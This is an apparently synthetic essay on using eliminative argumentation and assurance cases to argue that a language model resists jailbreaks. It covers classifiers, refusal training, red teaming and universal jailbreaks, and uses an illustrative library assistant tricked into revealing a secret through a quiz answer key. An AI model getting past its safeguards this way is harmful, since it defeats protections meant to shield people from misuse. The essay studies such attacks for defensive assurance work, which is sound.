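# Eliminative argumentation and the jailbreak resistance of language models

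## Safety arguments, safeguards and jailbreaks

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property. When the property is safety, engineers call it a safety case. Operators of nuclear plants and oil platforms write safety cases to explain to regulators why their installations are safe enough to run. Since about 2024, some developers of large AI models have included the idea in their safety policies. In eliminative argumentation, one way of building such a case, the writer lists the reasons to doubt that the system is safe and then defeats them one by one. It is unclear whether this method can support the claim that a language model resists jailbreaks (ways of prompting it that get past its protections), mostly because people keep inventing new jailbreaks.

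### What goes into an assurance case

A safety case begins with a claim about a whole system, such as "this platform is safe to operate". The writer splits the claim into subclaims that together imply it, and keeps splitting until a test result, a calculation or an inspection record can directly support each one. ISO/IEC (2011), in an international standard since replaced by a 2022 edition, also asks for explicit assumptions and for arguments that connect the levels. Without those arguments, the developer has only test reports. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, make the developer responsible for explaining why the evidence is enough. Until the explanation convinces them, reviewers should assume that the system is unsafe.

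Buhl and colleagues sketch a small safety case for an AI model to illustrate the parts of such a case, without vouching for its soundness. The main claim is that the model poses no unacceptable risk, defined as less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills a thousand people or more. The subclaims are that the model stays below certain capability "red lines", since a model that is unable to do the dangerous thing cannot cause the harm even if it tries. The evidence consists of evaluation results, a report from outside testers and a forecast of what later improvements might add. The case covers a model that anyone with a free online account can use, and it allows for about a year of better prompting and tooling and for some further training. Once improvements exceed that allowance, the developer has to write a new case.

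Britain introduced safety cases in 1965, for its nuclear industry, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally assured safety by following design rules, which they could do without assessing whether the whole installation was safe. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s brought this approach into question. One of them destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, in July 1988 and killed 167 people. The first of the public inquiry's 106 recommendations was that the law should require operators to submit a safety case for each installation (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). Regulations followed in 1992. Under their successor, *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, a safety case counts as "current"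 only once the authorities have accepted it. Rail, aviation, defence, medicine and car-making have their own versions of safety cases.

Buhl and colleagues cite engineers who think safety cases give a false sense of assurance, because a good one is very hard to write and about as hard to review. They also concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though practitioners mostly believe they do. Feakins and colleagues use the field's term for this failure, "paper safety", which means a document that someone writes after the fact to rubber-stamp a decision.

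AI developers came to safety cases through their company policies. In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies for managing severe risks from their most advanced models. Twelve companies had published such policies by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Such a policy covers every model a company makes, and the company uses a safety case to show that a particular model satisfies it. Anthropic's early policy already sketched "affirmative cases" for highly capable models, and Google DeepMind's named a "safety case with red team validation".

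The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made safety cases a research programme in 2024. *Safety cases at AISI* explains why. Models at the time lacked the abilities that certain severe harms require, so a developer could argue from tests showing that inability, but more capable models would need other arguments. Developers soon needed them for misuse. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) quotes 2025 warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic that their models were close to a threshold of dangerous capability, and Anthropic then activated stronger protections for its next release. If a model without safeguards could help an attacker, the developer has to base its argument on the safeguards. No one had a complete method for doing this, and *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*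 (Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) describes full and correct safety cases for frontier AI as still out of reach.

### How developers protect a deployed assistant

A safeguard is any measure that keeps a model from helping with harmful requests. Ideally the developer would delete the dangerous knowledge, but Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) reports that this has remained technically difficult and may also damage useful abilities. So most safeguards leave the model able to do the harmful thing and try to stop users from getting it to do so.

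The first safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline certain requests. Developers also add classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller AI systems. In the hypothetical deployment that Clymer and colleagues describe, an input classifier checks every request before the model receives it, and an output classifier checks the request and the reply together before the user sees anything. Either classifier can block the exchange immediately, and it logs the incident when it does. A user who keeps triggering them gets a suspension, then a warning, then a ban. Staff review the worst cases and can report the user to the authorities, and identity checks make it harder to return under another name. Developers also review past conversations for patterns of misuse that no single message would reveal.

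The developer in the same example also patches jailbreaks. It pays people who report them, buys others on black markets when the price is low enough, and retrains both the assistant and the classifiers on them every 24 hours. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* classes this kind of work as "maintenance safeguards", alongside "system safeguards" (refusal training, classifiers) and "access safeguards" (bans, identity checks). Maintenance matters because a safeguard that was good enough at release may not be once someone develops a new jailbreak.

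To make a classifier miss fewer harmful requests, a developer has to let it block more harmless ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" for its model Claude Fable 5, within which the classifiers block requests that are probably harmless. Researchers at Amazon reported a way past the safeguards, in an episode that led to the model's brief suspension. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts ordinary coding and debugging more often.

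Anthropic, like other developers, relies on "defence in depth", in which an attacker has to beat several imperfect layers of safeguards. The layers provide less protection together if an attack that beats one tends to beat the next as well. The layers also protect only models that the developer hosts. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, switch off the classifiers and cheaply strip out the refusal training.

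### Jailbreaks and red teams

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Suppose a library's AI assistant is instructed never to reveal the ending of a detective novel. A visitor asks who the killer is, and the assistant declines. The visitor then asks for a quiz on the book with an answer key, and the assistant names the killer in the key. The assistant had access to the name both times, but it refused only the direct request.

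A narrow jailbreak works for only one harmful request, while a universal jailbreak is a single technique that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of them. Definitions of a universal jailbreak vary in strictness. AISI defines it as an attack that works across a range of malicious requests to a given model. Clymer and colleagues require a mechanical procedure that takes a question and gets the same answer that a model without safeguards would give. A technique that got answers on most forbidden topics but garbled some of them could meet AISI's definition without meeting the stricter one.

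People also dispute what counts as a jailbreak. When a well-known hacker announced in 2026 that he had broken Fable 5, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that his post did not show a jailbreak, because a true jailbreak has to bypass the core safeguards and provide meaningful help. Anthropic's scheme for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks also excludes tricks that make the model reveal its system prompt (the standing instructions it works under), since the company publishes its system prompts.

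In red teaming, people or programs test the safeguards by trying to get past them. The testers may be employees, contractors, government evaluators or members of the public competing for prizes. The simplest measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain an answer the safeguards should have blocked. This rate depends heavily on which attacks the testers try. A developer can reduce it to zero by patching every technique in the test, but a technique outside the test may still work every time.

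UK AISI also measures the effort a jailbreak takes, which is harder to game. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. On the earlier one, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that worked as a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse. The later one took more than 7 hours, and the expert had to develop a new technique. This is progress, but AISI found it uneven, since other systems, and the same system on other topics, took much less time to jailbreak. Developers and evaluators have not agreed on any of these measures. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research centre GovAI, starts from the problem that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective.

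### What a failed search is worth

The usual evidence that a model resists jailbreaks is that testers tried to break it and failed. For Fable 5, Anthropic reported that the US government, AISI, private firms and its own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards, and that none of them had found a universal jailbreak. Testing on this scale by several independent teams is far better evidence than an afternoon of in-house testing, but it still provides little evidence about attacks that nobody tried.

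AISI's 7-hour result is a small example of the difficulty. If that expert had stopped after six hours, AISI could have truthfully reported that it had found no universal jailbreak. By the end of 2025, it had found one in every system it had tested. Universal jailbreaks have been found in later models too. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions one that got OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, and research that found tens to hundreds of them in two out of four frontier models by combining simple, public techniques.

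Developers know that their own failure to cause harm with a model is weak evidence that an outsider would fail too. Shah and colleagues call this inference naive, partly because a determined attacker may put in far more effort than the testers did. They propose giving the red team advantages that a real attacker would lack, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or looser classifier thresholds, and keeping it separate from the people who built the safeguards so that the two groups share fewer blind spots. AISI similarly says that before anyone trusts a failed search, the developer should argue that the searchers were capable and had good reason to succeed. These measures help a great deal to offset the difference in effort, but they help less with attacks that the red team does not think of.

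Feakins and colleagues object that developers of frontier AI present a system as safe because they could not find anything wrong with it, which they argue no other safety-critical industry would accept. An aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout its development, and the fact that it did not crash in testing is one piece of evidence among many. The criticism is fair, but the comparison understates how hard it is to show that an AI system is safe. Attackers study a system and improve their methods in response, unlike the birds in an engine maker's bird-strike tests. Even a developer who made careful decisions from the first day of training would still have to address attacks that do not exist yet.

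Eliminative argumentation offers a more disciplined way to use the testers' work. The developer writes down each reason to doubt that the model resists jailbreaks (the literature calls such a reason a defeater) and then shows that it is false. One doubt, which AISI raises, is that an attacker might converse with the model in a language that a weaker monitoring system does not understand. The developer can investigate that, fix it if necessary and move to the next. The finished argument has two premises:

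An eliminative argument that a language model resists jailbreaks has two premises. The completeness premise is that if the claim of resistance were false, at least one of the listed doubts would be true. The elimination premise is that every listed doubt is false.

C is the claim and D₁ to Dₙ are the listed doubts. The first premise is ¬C → (D₁ ∨ … ∨ Dₙ), and the second is ¬D₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬Dₙ. C follows logically from these premises, so anyone who rejects C must reject at least one of them.

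Red teaming mostly provides evidence about the elimination premise. Testers take an attack from the list, try it many times and report that it fails. This gives much weaker support to the completeness premise, since an attack missing from the list is usually one that no tester thought of. The librarian could make the assistant refuse every quiz ever devised, and it could still reveal the colonel's killer to somebody who asks for a crossword. Each premise therefore needs its own test. The first is whether anyone can have good grounds for thinking the list complete, and the second is whether anyone can show that every doubt on it is false.

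## How eliminative argumentation works

People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is. Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation*, illustrate this with the Nimrod, a military aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. The Nimrod had a safety case, but according to the inquiry into the crash, everyone involved treated it as paperwork because the fleet had been flying for 30 years and they assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway". In eliminative argumentation, the engineer must instead start from reasons to think that the system is unsafe.

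### Where the method comes from

In a NASA memorandum, *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, Graydon (2016) traces the idea to Francis Bacon, who proposed a new scientific method in 1620. A scientist using it to study heat would draw up three tables: things that are hot, such as sunlight and lightning; similar things that are not; and things whose heat varies. She would then look for an explanation that fits all three. Bacon scorned reasoning that only collects favourable instances, because one counterexample refutes a general rule however many instances agree with it. He thought a rule gains support by holding in many different circumstances. He planned to explain the procedure more exactly in a later volume but never did.

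The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen worked out an exact version in the second half of the twentieth century. He illustrated it with Karl von Frisch's research on whether bees can tell colours apart. Von Frisch placed a transparent source of sugar on blue cardboard and watched whether the bees came back. Returning bees could have been following the colour, or the shape or smell of the food source. Von Frisch therefore varied the shape and smell as well, since repeating the original trial, even a hundred times, would not have ruled them out.

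In Cohen's system, each field of research has a list of variables that can refute its hypotheses, ordered from most to least likely to do so. The first test varies the first variable, the second varies the first two, and so on up to test n. A hypothesis that passes every test up to and including test i, but no further, has support i|n, which Cohen called its Baconian probability. If two hypotheses face the same tests, the one with the higher number has better support, because each test includes the ones before it. The number is a rank, like a finishing position in a race, so it makes no sense to add or average these numbers. Repeating a test cannot raise a hypothesis's rank, though it may lower it by exposing an earlier mistake.

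David Schum later applied Cohen's ranks to chains of reasoning, such as the one from a witness's testimony to the event he describes. The witness may not believe what he says, he may believe it for reasons other than what he saw, or he may be mistaken about what he saw. Each link has its own list of questions, and the unanswered ones add up along the chain. A safety case is also a chain of reasoning, from test reports to a claim about the whole system.

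The other source of the method is the study of defeasible reasoning, in which an argument can be rationally compelling and still give way to new information. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, write its general form as follows:

if E then (usually) C unless R, S, T, …

E is the evidence, C is the claim, and R, S and T are exceptions. The list ends in dots because nobody ever knows all the exceptions. Stephen Toulmin argued in 1958 that practical arguments work like this, and that formal logic misrepresents them. John Pollock later distinguished two kinds of exception, or defeater, and Henry Prakken drew attention to a third.

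Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, who worked at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, combined the two traditions. An engineer can use the kinds of defeater to work out where to look for doubts, and Cohen's induction explains why removing those doubts should make her more confident. They published the theory in 2012 and a worked example in 2013, and gave the method its present name in a much longer technical report in 2015.

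### Three kinds of defeater

*Eliminative Induction*, a short 2013 paper by Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, explains the kinds of defeater using the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. This argument relies on the rule that if something is a bird, it can fly.

Three kinds of defeater can attack the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. A rebutting defeater attacks the claim. If Tweety is a penguin, it cannot fly. An undermining defeater attacks the evidence. If Tweety is a bat, it is not a bird, although it may still be able to fly. An undercutting defeater attacks the step from the evidence to the claim. If Tweety is a juvenile of a species that flies, the fact that it is a bird does not settle whether it can fly.

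Rebutting and undercutting defeaters are easy to confuse because both make the conclusion doubtful. The 2012 report illustrates the difference with an argument adapted from Toulmin: Harry was born in Bermuda, so he is a British citizen. If Harry has renounced his citizenship, the claim is false, and the defeater is rebutting. If his parents were both American citizens with no legal settlement in Bermuda, the defeater is undercutting. His place of birth then does not make him British, but the claim may still be true, since he could have lived in the United Kingdom and obtained citizenship later. The distinction matters less to an engineer than to a philosopher, because the engineer has to remove both kinds of doubt before relying on the argument.

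The claim that the library assistant won't reveal the ending of a detective novel could face all three kinds of defeater. A visitor might get the ending by asking for a quiz, which would rebut the claim. The testers might have examined last month's version of the assistant, which would undermine their report. Or they might have examined the right version but tested it only in English, which would undercut the inference from their failure to get the ending to the claim.

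### The keypad

The worked example from 2013 concerns a medical device whose users type in its settings. The claim is that the designers have dealt with entry errors caused by the keypad's design. Goodenough and colleagues begin with the rebutting defeaters, which here are design faults that would make the claim false. They find three: a user might press two keys when aiming for one, different users might read the key markings differently, or one press might register twice (engineers call this "bounce").

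A confidence map is a diagram of the argument that shows the claims, the evidence, the rules that connect them and, in red octagons, the defeaters. Writing down the rules is useful because an ordinary safety case usually leaves them implicit. Here the rule is that if the designers have dealt with every identified design fault, they have dealt with the entry errors. Its undercutting defeater is that someone may have failed to identify a fault. The completeness premise therefore appears in the map as another doubt that somebody has to resolve.

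The confidence map then replaces the doubt about the markings with the claim that they are unambiguous, and lists what would count against that claim. Experts reviewing the keypad might find an ambiguity, or logs from trials might show users making mistakes because of one. The review found no ambiguities, and the logs contain no user errors. An ordinary safety case would end there, but the confidence map also lists reasons why each piece of evidence might be wrong or might prove too little.

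| Evidence | Doubt | Kind | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review found no ambiguities | The experts reviewed a design that is not the current one | Undermining | Closed |
| Expert review found no ambiguities | The review process was deficient | Undercutting | Closed |
| Logs show no user errors | The logs are inaccurate | Undermining | Closed |
| Logs show no user errors | There were too few trials to meet every ambiguous situation | Undercutting | Closed |
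| Logs show no user errors | The users were not typical | Undercutting | Open |
| Logs show no user errors | The conditions of use were not typical | Undercutting | Open |

The second doubt in the table, that the review process might have been deficient, shows how a branch ends. The process followed accepted practice for such reviews, and the authors see no credible reason to doubt that, so they mark the branch as finished.

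The map contains eight doubts about the markings, but the authors count only the six in the table, which are at the ends of the branches or nearest to them. These six refine the other two, which are the general doubts that a review or the logs might reveal an ambiguity, so counting all eight would count the same worries twice. Four of the six are closed, so the authors write their confidence that the markings are unambiguous as 4|6.

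This number covers only the markings. Nobody has yet worked on the accidental double press, the bounce or the possibility of a missed design fault. Counting these three open doubts as well would put the claim about the whole keypad at 4|9.

### What 4|6 means

Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, defines confidence as "absence of doubt". On this view, a score of 4|6 means that four of six identified doubts have been closed, and does not measure how probable the claim is. A score of 0|6 would not suggest that the claim is false, only that nobody has closed any of the doubts. A score of 6|6 means that people have closed every doubt they have identified.

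A score such as 4|6 also can't be reduced like a fraction. In the 2012 report, Goodenough and colleagues warn against reducing two out of four to one out of two, since the first leaves two doubts open and the second leaves one. Their example is a program made of four blocks of code. They ask whether any block contains an error so gross that the program fails every time it runs that block. A single test runs three of the blocks without trouble, which closes three of four doubts. But there are only two routes through the program, and an engineer who had listed her doubts by route would have closed one of two. The evidence is the same either way, and the same block remains untested. Goodenough and colleagues therefore tell readers to look at the residual doubts and pay little attention to the total.

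They use the same program to compare their count with ordinary probability, and find the count more insightful. Suppose that each block has one chance in a thousand of containing such an error. Before any testing, the probability that the program has none is 0.999⁴, or about 0.996. The test raises it only slightly, to 0.999, while the count goes from none out of four to three out of four. The count does direct the engineer to the block that nobody has run, but she would also want to know that this block was very unlikely to contain an error in the first place, which she can learn from the probability.

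An eliminative argument can still include probabilities as part of its claim. Graydon reproduces an example from the 2015 report in which a system counts as reliable if it fails less than once in a thousand uses, with 99% statistical certainty. The corresponding doubt is that at least one failure will occur in 4,603 random tests. A system that failed exactly once in a thousand uses would have a probability of 0.999⁴⁶⁰³, or about 1%, of passing all of them, so passing them all eliminates the doubt. Further successful tests add no confidence. In a similar example with 15,000 tests, the 2012 report notes that running 30,000 would not increase confidence, because the doubt would already have been eliminated.

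This is also why Goodenough and colleagues call a passed test "meaningless" on its own. The error-free keypad logs matter because somebody had asked whether users would make mistakes with ambiguous keys. If all the trial users had helped design the keypad, even very long logs would leave that question open. Likewise, a developer who reports a thousand hours of failed attacks on a model has not yet said which doubts the attacks eliminated.

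Sometimes an engineer investigates a doubt and finds that it is justified. The 2012 report gives the example of a system that occasionally fails at low temperatures. Its developers can fix the system, or they can narrow the claim by telling customers not to use it below freezing. Goodenough later added that the developers may be able to show that the reported failure was not a failure, and that otherwise they can accept less confidence by adding a new defeater or reopening one they had closed.

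### What users report

BlackBerry QNX sells an operating system for equipment in which a software fault could hurt someone, and outside auditors certify it. Between 2010 and 2016, the company wrote six assurance cases for the system, each in two versions. One version used Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way of drawing claims and evidence as connected boxes. The other used a network of probabilities, which the company's own safety engineers found more convincing. All six cases satisfied the auditors. *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019) reports that QNX switched to eliminative argumentation for its 2018 certification and found more than twenty problems that the earlier cases had missed. Some needed changes that would take time, and the company sent the certification body thirteen requests. In each, it admitted a problem and set out a plan to fix it.

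Hobbs attributes much of this to how the engineers writing the case asked their questions. QNX requires programmers to publish the results of an automatic code check whenever they submit a change for review. In earlier years the engineers had asked whether programmers followed this rule, and the programmers had said yes. In 2018 the engineers asked whether anyone could think of a time when this had not happened. Some programmers recalled that when a reviewer sent a change back and the programmer resubmitted it, the new results did not always appear. They had been uneasy about this for some time, but it had never seemed serious enough to report.

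In another case, the engineers doubted whether the company's safety-related bug reports reached customers on time, and they found that the regular schedule sometimes slipped. They also doubted whether the errors they deliberately introduced into the running system during fault-injection tests resembled the random errors that occur in real use. The injected errors did not fully resemble real ones, which left some doubt, so the engineers began making the tests more realistic.

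Hobbs concedes that ordinary audits could have found every problem he describes. Six such audits had missed them, which is fairly good evidence for the new method. But the evidence is one company's account of one product, and no comparison team spent the same effort looking for problems by another method.

The Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, accelerates beams of particles that could wreck the machine if they went astray. A machine protection system has to extract the beams within 400 microseconds of a fault. *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases*, by Viger, Joyce and colleagues, describes an eliminative argument that this system protects the collider from stray beams. Four people wrote the argument, three of them from Critical Systems Labs, a Canadian safety consultancy. They worked from public documents, spent about 92 working days and produced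 a map with 506 elements, 105 of which were defeaters.

One branch of the argument claims that when the signal permitting the beam to keep running is withdrawn, the change will take less than 100 microseconds to reach the equipment that extracts the beam. Damage to the transmission lines could prevent this. But damaged lines carry no signal, and the equipment treats the absence of a signal as an order to extract the beam. The design therefore removes the doubt, which supports the claim more strongly than a test in which the lines happened to survive.

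Three senior CERN experts then reviewed the argument and confirmed ten defeaters that the public documents had not dealt with in detail. *Assurance Case Arguments in the Large*, an earlier paper on the same argument by Millet, Diemert and colleagues, calls the ten "unmitigated risks". The weaker description seems safer, because the team had only public documents, and during the review CERN's experts explained how the machine already dealt with several other doubts that had looked open.

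Viger and colleagues also estimate how complete their list was. The experts agreed with all 102 defeaters that the team had marked as relevant, and they identified six more. Of those six, the team had dismissed two as irrelevant, written three as claims, and missed one entirely. The team had therefore found 102 of 108, or 94%, which is impressive for outsiders. But the 108 include only doubts that the team or the experts thought of, so the figure measures how well the two groups agreed about a well-documented machine that had been running for years. It gives little idea of how many doubts both groups missed.

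In 2020 Simon Diemert and Jeff Joyce, both of Critical Systems Labs, described using the method on seven software-intensive systems. According to Viger and colleagues' summary of that account, engineers found the method easy to learn, and it helped them review uncertainties critically. Millet and colleagues report that the residual doubts were useful for explaining risks to managers, regulators and customers. These benefits are plausible, but most of the evidence comes from people with a stake in the method. Critical Systems Labs also makes the software the CERN team used to draw its map, and two of the method's inventors wrote the 2023 paper with Diemert and Joyce.

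### Grave doubts and trivial ones

The count gives every doubt the same weight. Graydon objects to this with two reasons to distrust a software test report. The testers may have run the wrong version of the software, or a random memory error may have corrupted the report while somebody was typing it up. Both are possible, but any sensible engineer would worry about the first and dismiss the second. Closing either one gives the same score, 1|2.

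Cohen had foreseen the problem. He considered counting the tests that a hypothesis had passed but rejected the idea, partly because some variables are far better than others at exposing a false hypothesis. For a hypothesis about bird plumage, whether a bird is mating probably matters more than the temperature. His own tests are ordered and cumulative, so a hypothesis can reach a high rank only by first passing the tests most likely to expose it if it is false. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein kept his notation but dropped the ordering. Graydon argues that this removed the reason a higher number had meant better support.

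The three engineers acknowledged in 2012 that some defeaters are more likely than others and promised to study the matter. They later replied, in a passage Graydon quotes, that weights are "not essential". They argued that a developer would leave out negligible doubts, just as she would not pad a safety case with negligible hazards to take credit for removing them. Graydon answers that even honest engineers can divide the same uncertainty into different numbers of doubts, as the program with four blocks and two routes shows. The engineers' reply also deals only with trivial doubts, but two doubts can both belong on the list when one is much more serious than the other. A model with 19 of 20 doubts closed would score 19|20 even if the last doubt was a known universal jailbreak.

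Calculating with the counts makes the problem worse. Graydon describes a proposal by Duan and colleagues to convert them into a probability distribution, in which eight closed doubts out of ten give more confidence than four out of five. An engineer could then raise the calculated confidence by splitting every doubt in two, without gathering new evidence. Graydon recommends giving the count a different name from Cohen's measure and telling readers that nobody has shown it to be valid.

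He is right about the number, but the method doesn't need it. Its inventors direct readers to the residual doubts, and readers who can see those doubts can judge how serious they are. Hobbs describes QNX's approach as not quantitative, though the company was still exploring ways to weigh evidence. Diemert and colleagues grade confidence as unknown, low, moderate or high, and ask the writer to justify each grade. They allow moderate confidence that code has no defects if it has passed inspection and testing, and reserve high confidence for code that also has a formal proof. These grades rely on judgement, but reviewers can at least see and dispute it.

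### When to stop doubting

Anyone can question a piece of evidence, then question whatever the engineer offers in its defence, and continue indefinitely. Goodenough and colleagues admit that this disturbs most people new to the method. They end a line of argument when a claim or defeater is so obvious that no further doubt about it is credible, and more argument would not make anyone more confident. In the 2015 report, as Graydon describes it, the writer can end a branch by marking a rule "OK", which means that the rule is true by definition and so nothing could undercut it. The writer can also end a branch with "Assumed OK", which means that raising another doubt seems unproductive. A reviewer may challenge any "Assumed OK" in the map.

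The authors defend the rule by pointing out that in every safety case, engineers decide at some point that they have considered enough, and new information can always force them to reopen the question. A confidence map at least shows where they stopped. This is a good answer to someone who demands a justification for every justification, but it means the method relies on the judgement of the people using it. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, warn that the human judgement behind assurance cases is fallible and prone to confirmation bias.

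Diemert and colleagues prefer to say that an engineer "resolves" a doubt, because in many cases she can only reduce it until it no longer threatens the argument. She records other doubts as residual, meaning that she has not resolved them but considers them acceptable. Both practices are sensible, but neither satisfies the elimination premise, which requires every listed doubt to be false. An engineer who has only reduced her doubts must draw a weaker conclusion, and a hundred small doubts can add up to a large one.

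The stopping rule works best for doubts about evidence already in the map. It helps less with doubts nobody has raised, since an engineer cannot judge whether a doubt is credible before she has thought of it. At CERN, Millet and colleagues tracked how quickly the team was adding defeaters, as a sign of how well its members understood the machine and how mature the argument was. A falling rate could mean that the list is nearly complete, or that the team has run out of ideas. Diemert and colleagues accept that listing doubts only replaces one question with another, "Have all doubts been identified?" They say that answering it needs a separate argument, for instance that experienced people searched for doubts systematically. Even then, they say, some doubt will remain.

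The same question applies to the program with four blocks. If every block has run successfully at least once, then by definition no block contains a gross error. But this covers the whole program only if nobody left a block off the list. An engineer can check the list against the program's code, which contains every block. Someone listing the ways to jailbreak a language model has no comparable text to check against.

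## The premise that no doubt is missing

In an eliminative argument, the completeness premise is that if the claim C were false, at least one of the listed doubts, D₁ to Dₙ, would be true. The elimination premise is that none of them is true, so C follows directly.

Without the completeness premise, the conclusion does not follow. Suppose the library lists only quizzes and questions in French as ways to get the ending of the novel out of its assistant. Even if both doubts are false, a user might still get the ending with a crossword.

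The completeness premise can also be true by luck. In classical logic, "if the claim is false, then one of these doubts is true" is true whenever the claim is true. If the assistant resists every trick, every list of doubts is complete, even an empty one. But to know that its list was complete for this reason, the library would first have to know that the assistant resists every trick, so it needs grounds for trusting the list that don't depend on the claim.

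### Denying the antecedent

People usually draw up such a list by asking what would make the claim false. This gives them a different premise:

(D₁ ∨ … ∨ Dₙ) → ¬C

If the quiz works, the assistant does not keep the secret. The quiz fails, but it doesn't follow that the assistant keeps the secret. Drawing that conclusion is a mistake logicians call denying the antecedent. Similarly, rain would have made the street wet, but the lack of rain doesn't mean the street is dry, because a neighbour may have just washed his car there.

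Bloomfield and colleagues' Assurance 2.0, a strict way of writing assurance cases, guards against this mistake. An engineer marks each claim as true, false or unsupported. If a subclaim turns out to be false, she marks the claim above it as unsupported rather than false, because that claim might still be true for some other reason.

An engineer who prefers eliminative argumentation can use it in this system by attaching an "exact defeater" to the main claim. An exact defeater is a doubt that states the opposite of the claim it attacks. For example, "the light is faulty" is an exact defeater for "the light is OK". The claim is true if she refutes the exact defeater and false if she confirms it. Bloomfield and colleagues call other doubts exploratory. Confirming an exploratory doubt, such as "the testers examined last month's version of the assistant", leaves the claim unsupported but does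 not show that it is false.

She then divides the exact defeater into possible faults. A newly installed light could be faulty because of its bulb, its switch or its wiring. Bloomfield and colleagues call this a disjunctive decomposition, because any one fault is enough to make the light faulty. In a positive case, the engineer would join the parts with "and", arguing that the bulb, the switch and the wiring all work.

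If the engineer refutes all three faults, she has proved that the three parts work, but not that the light works, unless nothing else could be wrong with it. The rules of Assurance 2.0 lead to the same result. In a disjunctive decomposition, she can mark "the light is faulty" as true if she confirms one of the faults, but otherwise she has to mark it as unsupported. If the rules are applied strictly, the claim that the light is OK therefore remains unsupported even after she has ruled out faults in the bulb, the switch and the wiring.

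Bloomfield and colleagues accept that falsehood can pass upwards when the parts are together equivalent to the whole. For the light, this equivalence means that a fault in any of the three parts would make the light faulty, and that no other fault could. The second condition is the completeness premise.

### An overlooked case

Bloomfield and colleagues also develop the light example as a positive case. An engineer shows that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are OK. She also needs a side claim, a supporting claim that justifies how she has divided the problem. Here, it is that she has only these three cases to consider.

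Somebody then doubts the side claim, because any of the three parts could work today and fail soon. The engineer first finds that the bulb is an LED, which has a long life, so she can refute the worry that it will wear out. Nobody has checked how long the switch and the wiring will last, so the doubt remains open and the side claim becomes unsupported. The claim that the light is OK also becomes unsupported, although nobody has found anything wrong with the light.

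The engineer's list of three parts was complete for the question of whether the light works now, but not for whether it will keep working. Bloomfield and colleagues note that in a fuller case, the doubt would probably concern the vague word "OK". They suggest claiming instead that the light works now and that users can expect it to keep working for a stated time under a stated pattern of use. An engineer can't judge whether a list of doubts is complete until she has decided exactly what the claim means.

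In another of their examples, a system has two redundant subsystems and needs only one of them. An engineer has to check that the system is safe when only the first works, when only the second works, and when both work. People could easily miss the last case, in which the subsystems might interfere with each other, even though the list has only three entries.

### Adding "or something else"

There is an easy way to make any list complete. The engineer adds one last doubt, that the claim is false for a reason not on the list:

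Dₙ₊₁ = ¬C ∧ ¬D₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬Dₙ

The completeness premise is now true by definition. If the claim is false, then either one of the original doubts is true or the new one is. But the engineer also has to close the new doubt by showing that it is false. This means showing that

C ∨ D₁ ∨ … ∨ Dₙ

which is logically equivalent to ¬C → (D₁ ∨ … ∨ Dₙ), the completeness premise for the original list. She has moved the problem from the first premise to the second. And if she has already closed the original doubts, the only way for this statement to be true is for C to be true. To close the last entry, she would have to prove the very claim that the list was supposed to help her prove.

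The inventors of eliminative argumentation use such entries themselves. In Goodenough's slides, one doubt reads "Unless there are other kinds of errors", and the keypad map has a similar one. The entry is a useful reminder, and a list that includes it can't reach n|n unless someone has defended the completeness of the rest. But it adds only one open doubt to the score, however much the list has missed.

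Without an estimate of what the list omits, the developer can't accept the last entry, "some way of jailbreaking the model that is not on our list", as a small residual doubt. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) allow engineers to leave a doubt unresolved if they can show that its risk is low enough, given how likely they are to be wrong about it and how bad the result could be. For example, if a system can withstand the failure of one sensor, engineers can use records of how often sensors fail to estimate the risk of two failing together. A developer has no comparable record for unlisted jailbreaks, and one of them could cause the harm that the safeguards are there to prevent.

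Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, makes a similar point about arguments whose premises strongly suggest a conclusion without proving it. Such an argument must lack some premise that would make it conclusive. An engineer who knew anything about the missing premise would be irresponsible to leave it out. Since she has left it out, she must know nothing about it, including how much doubt it should cause her.

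### The same premise in a positive case

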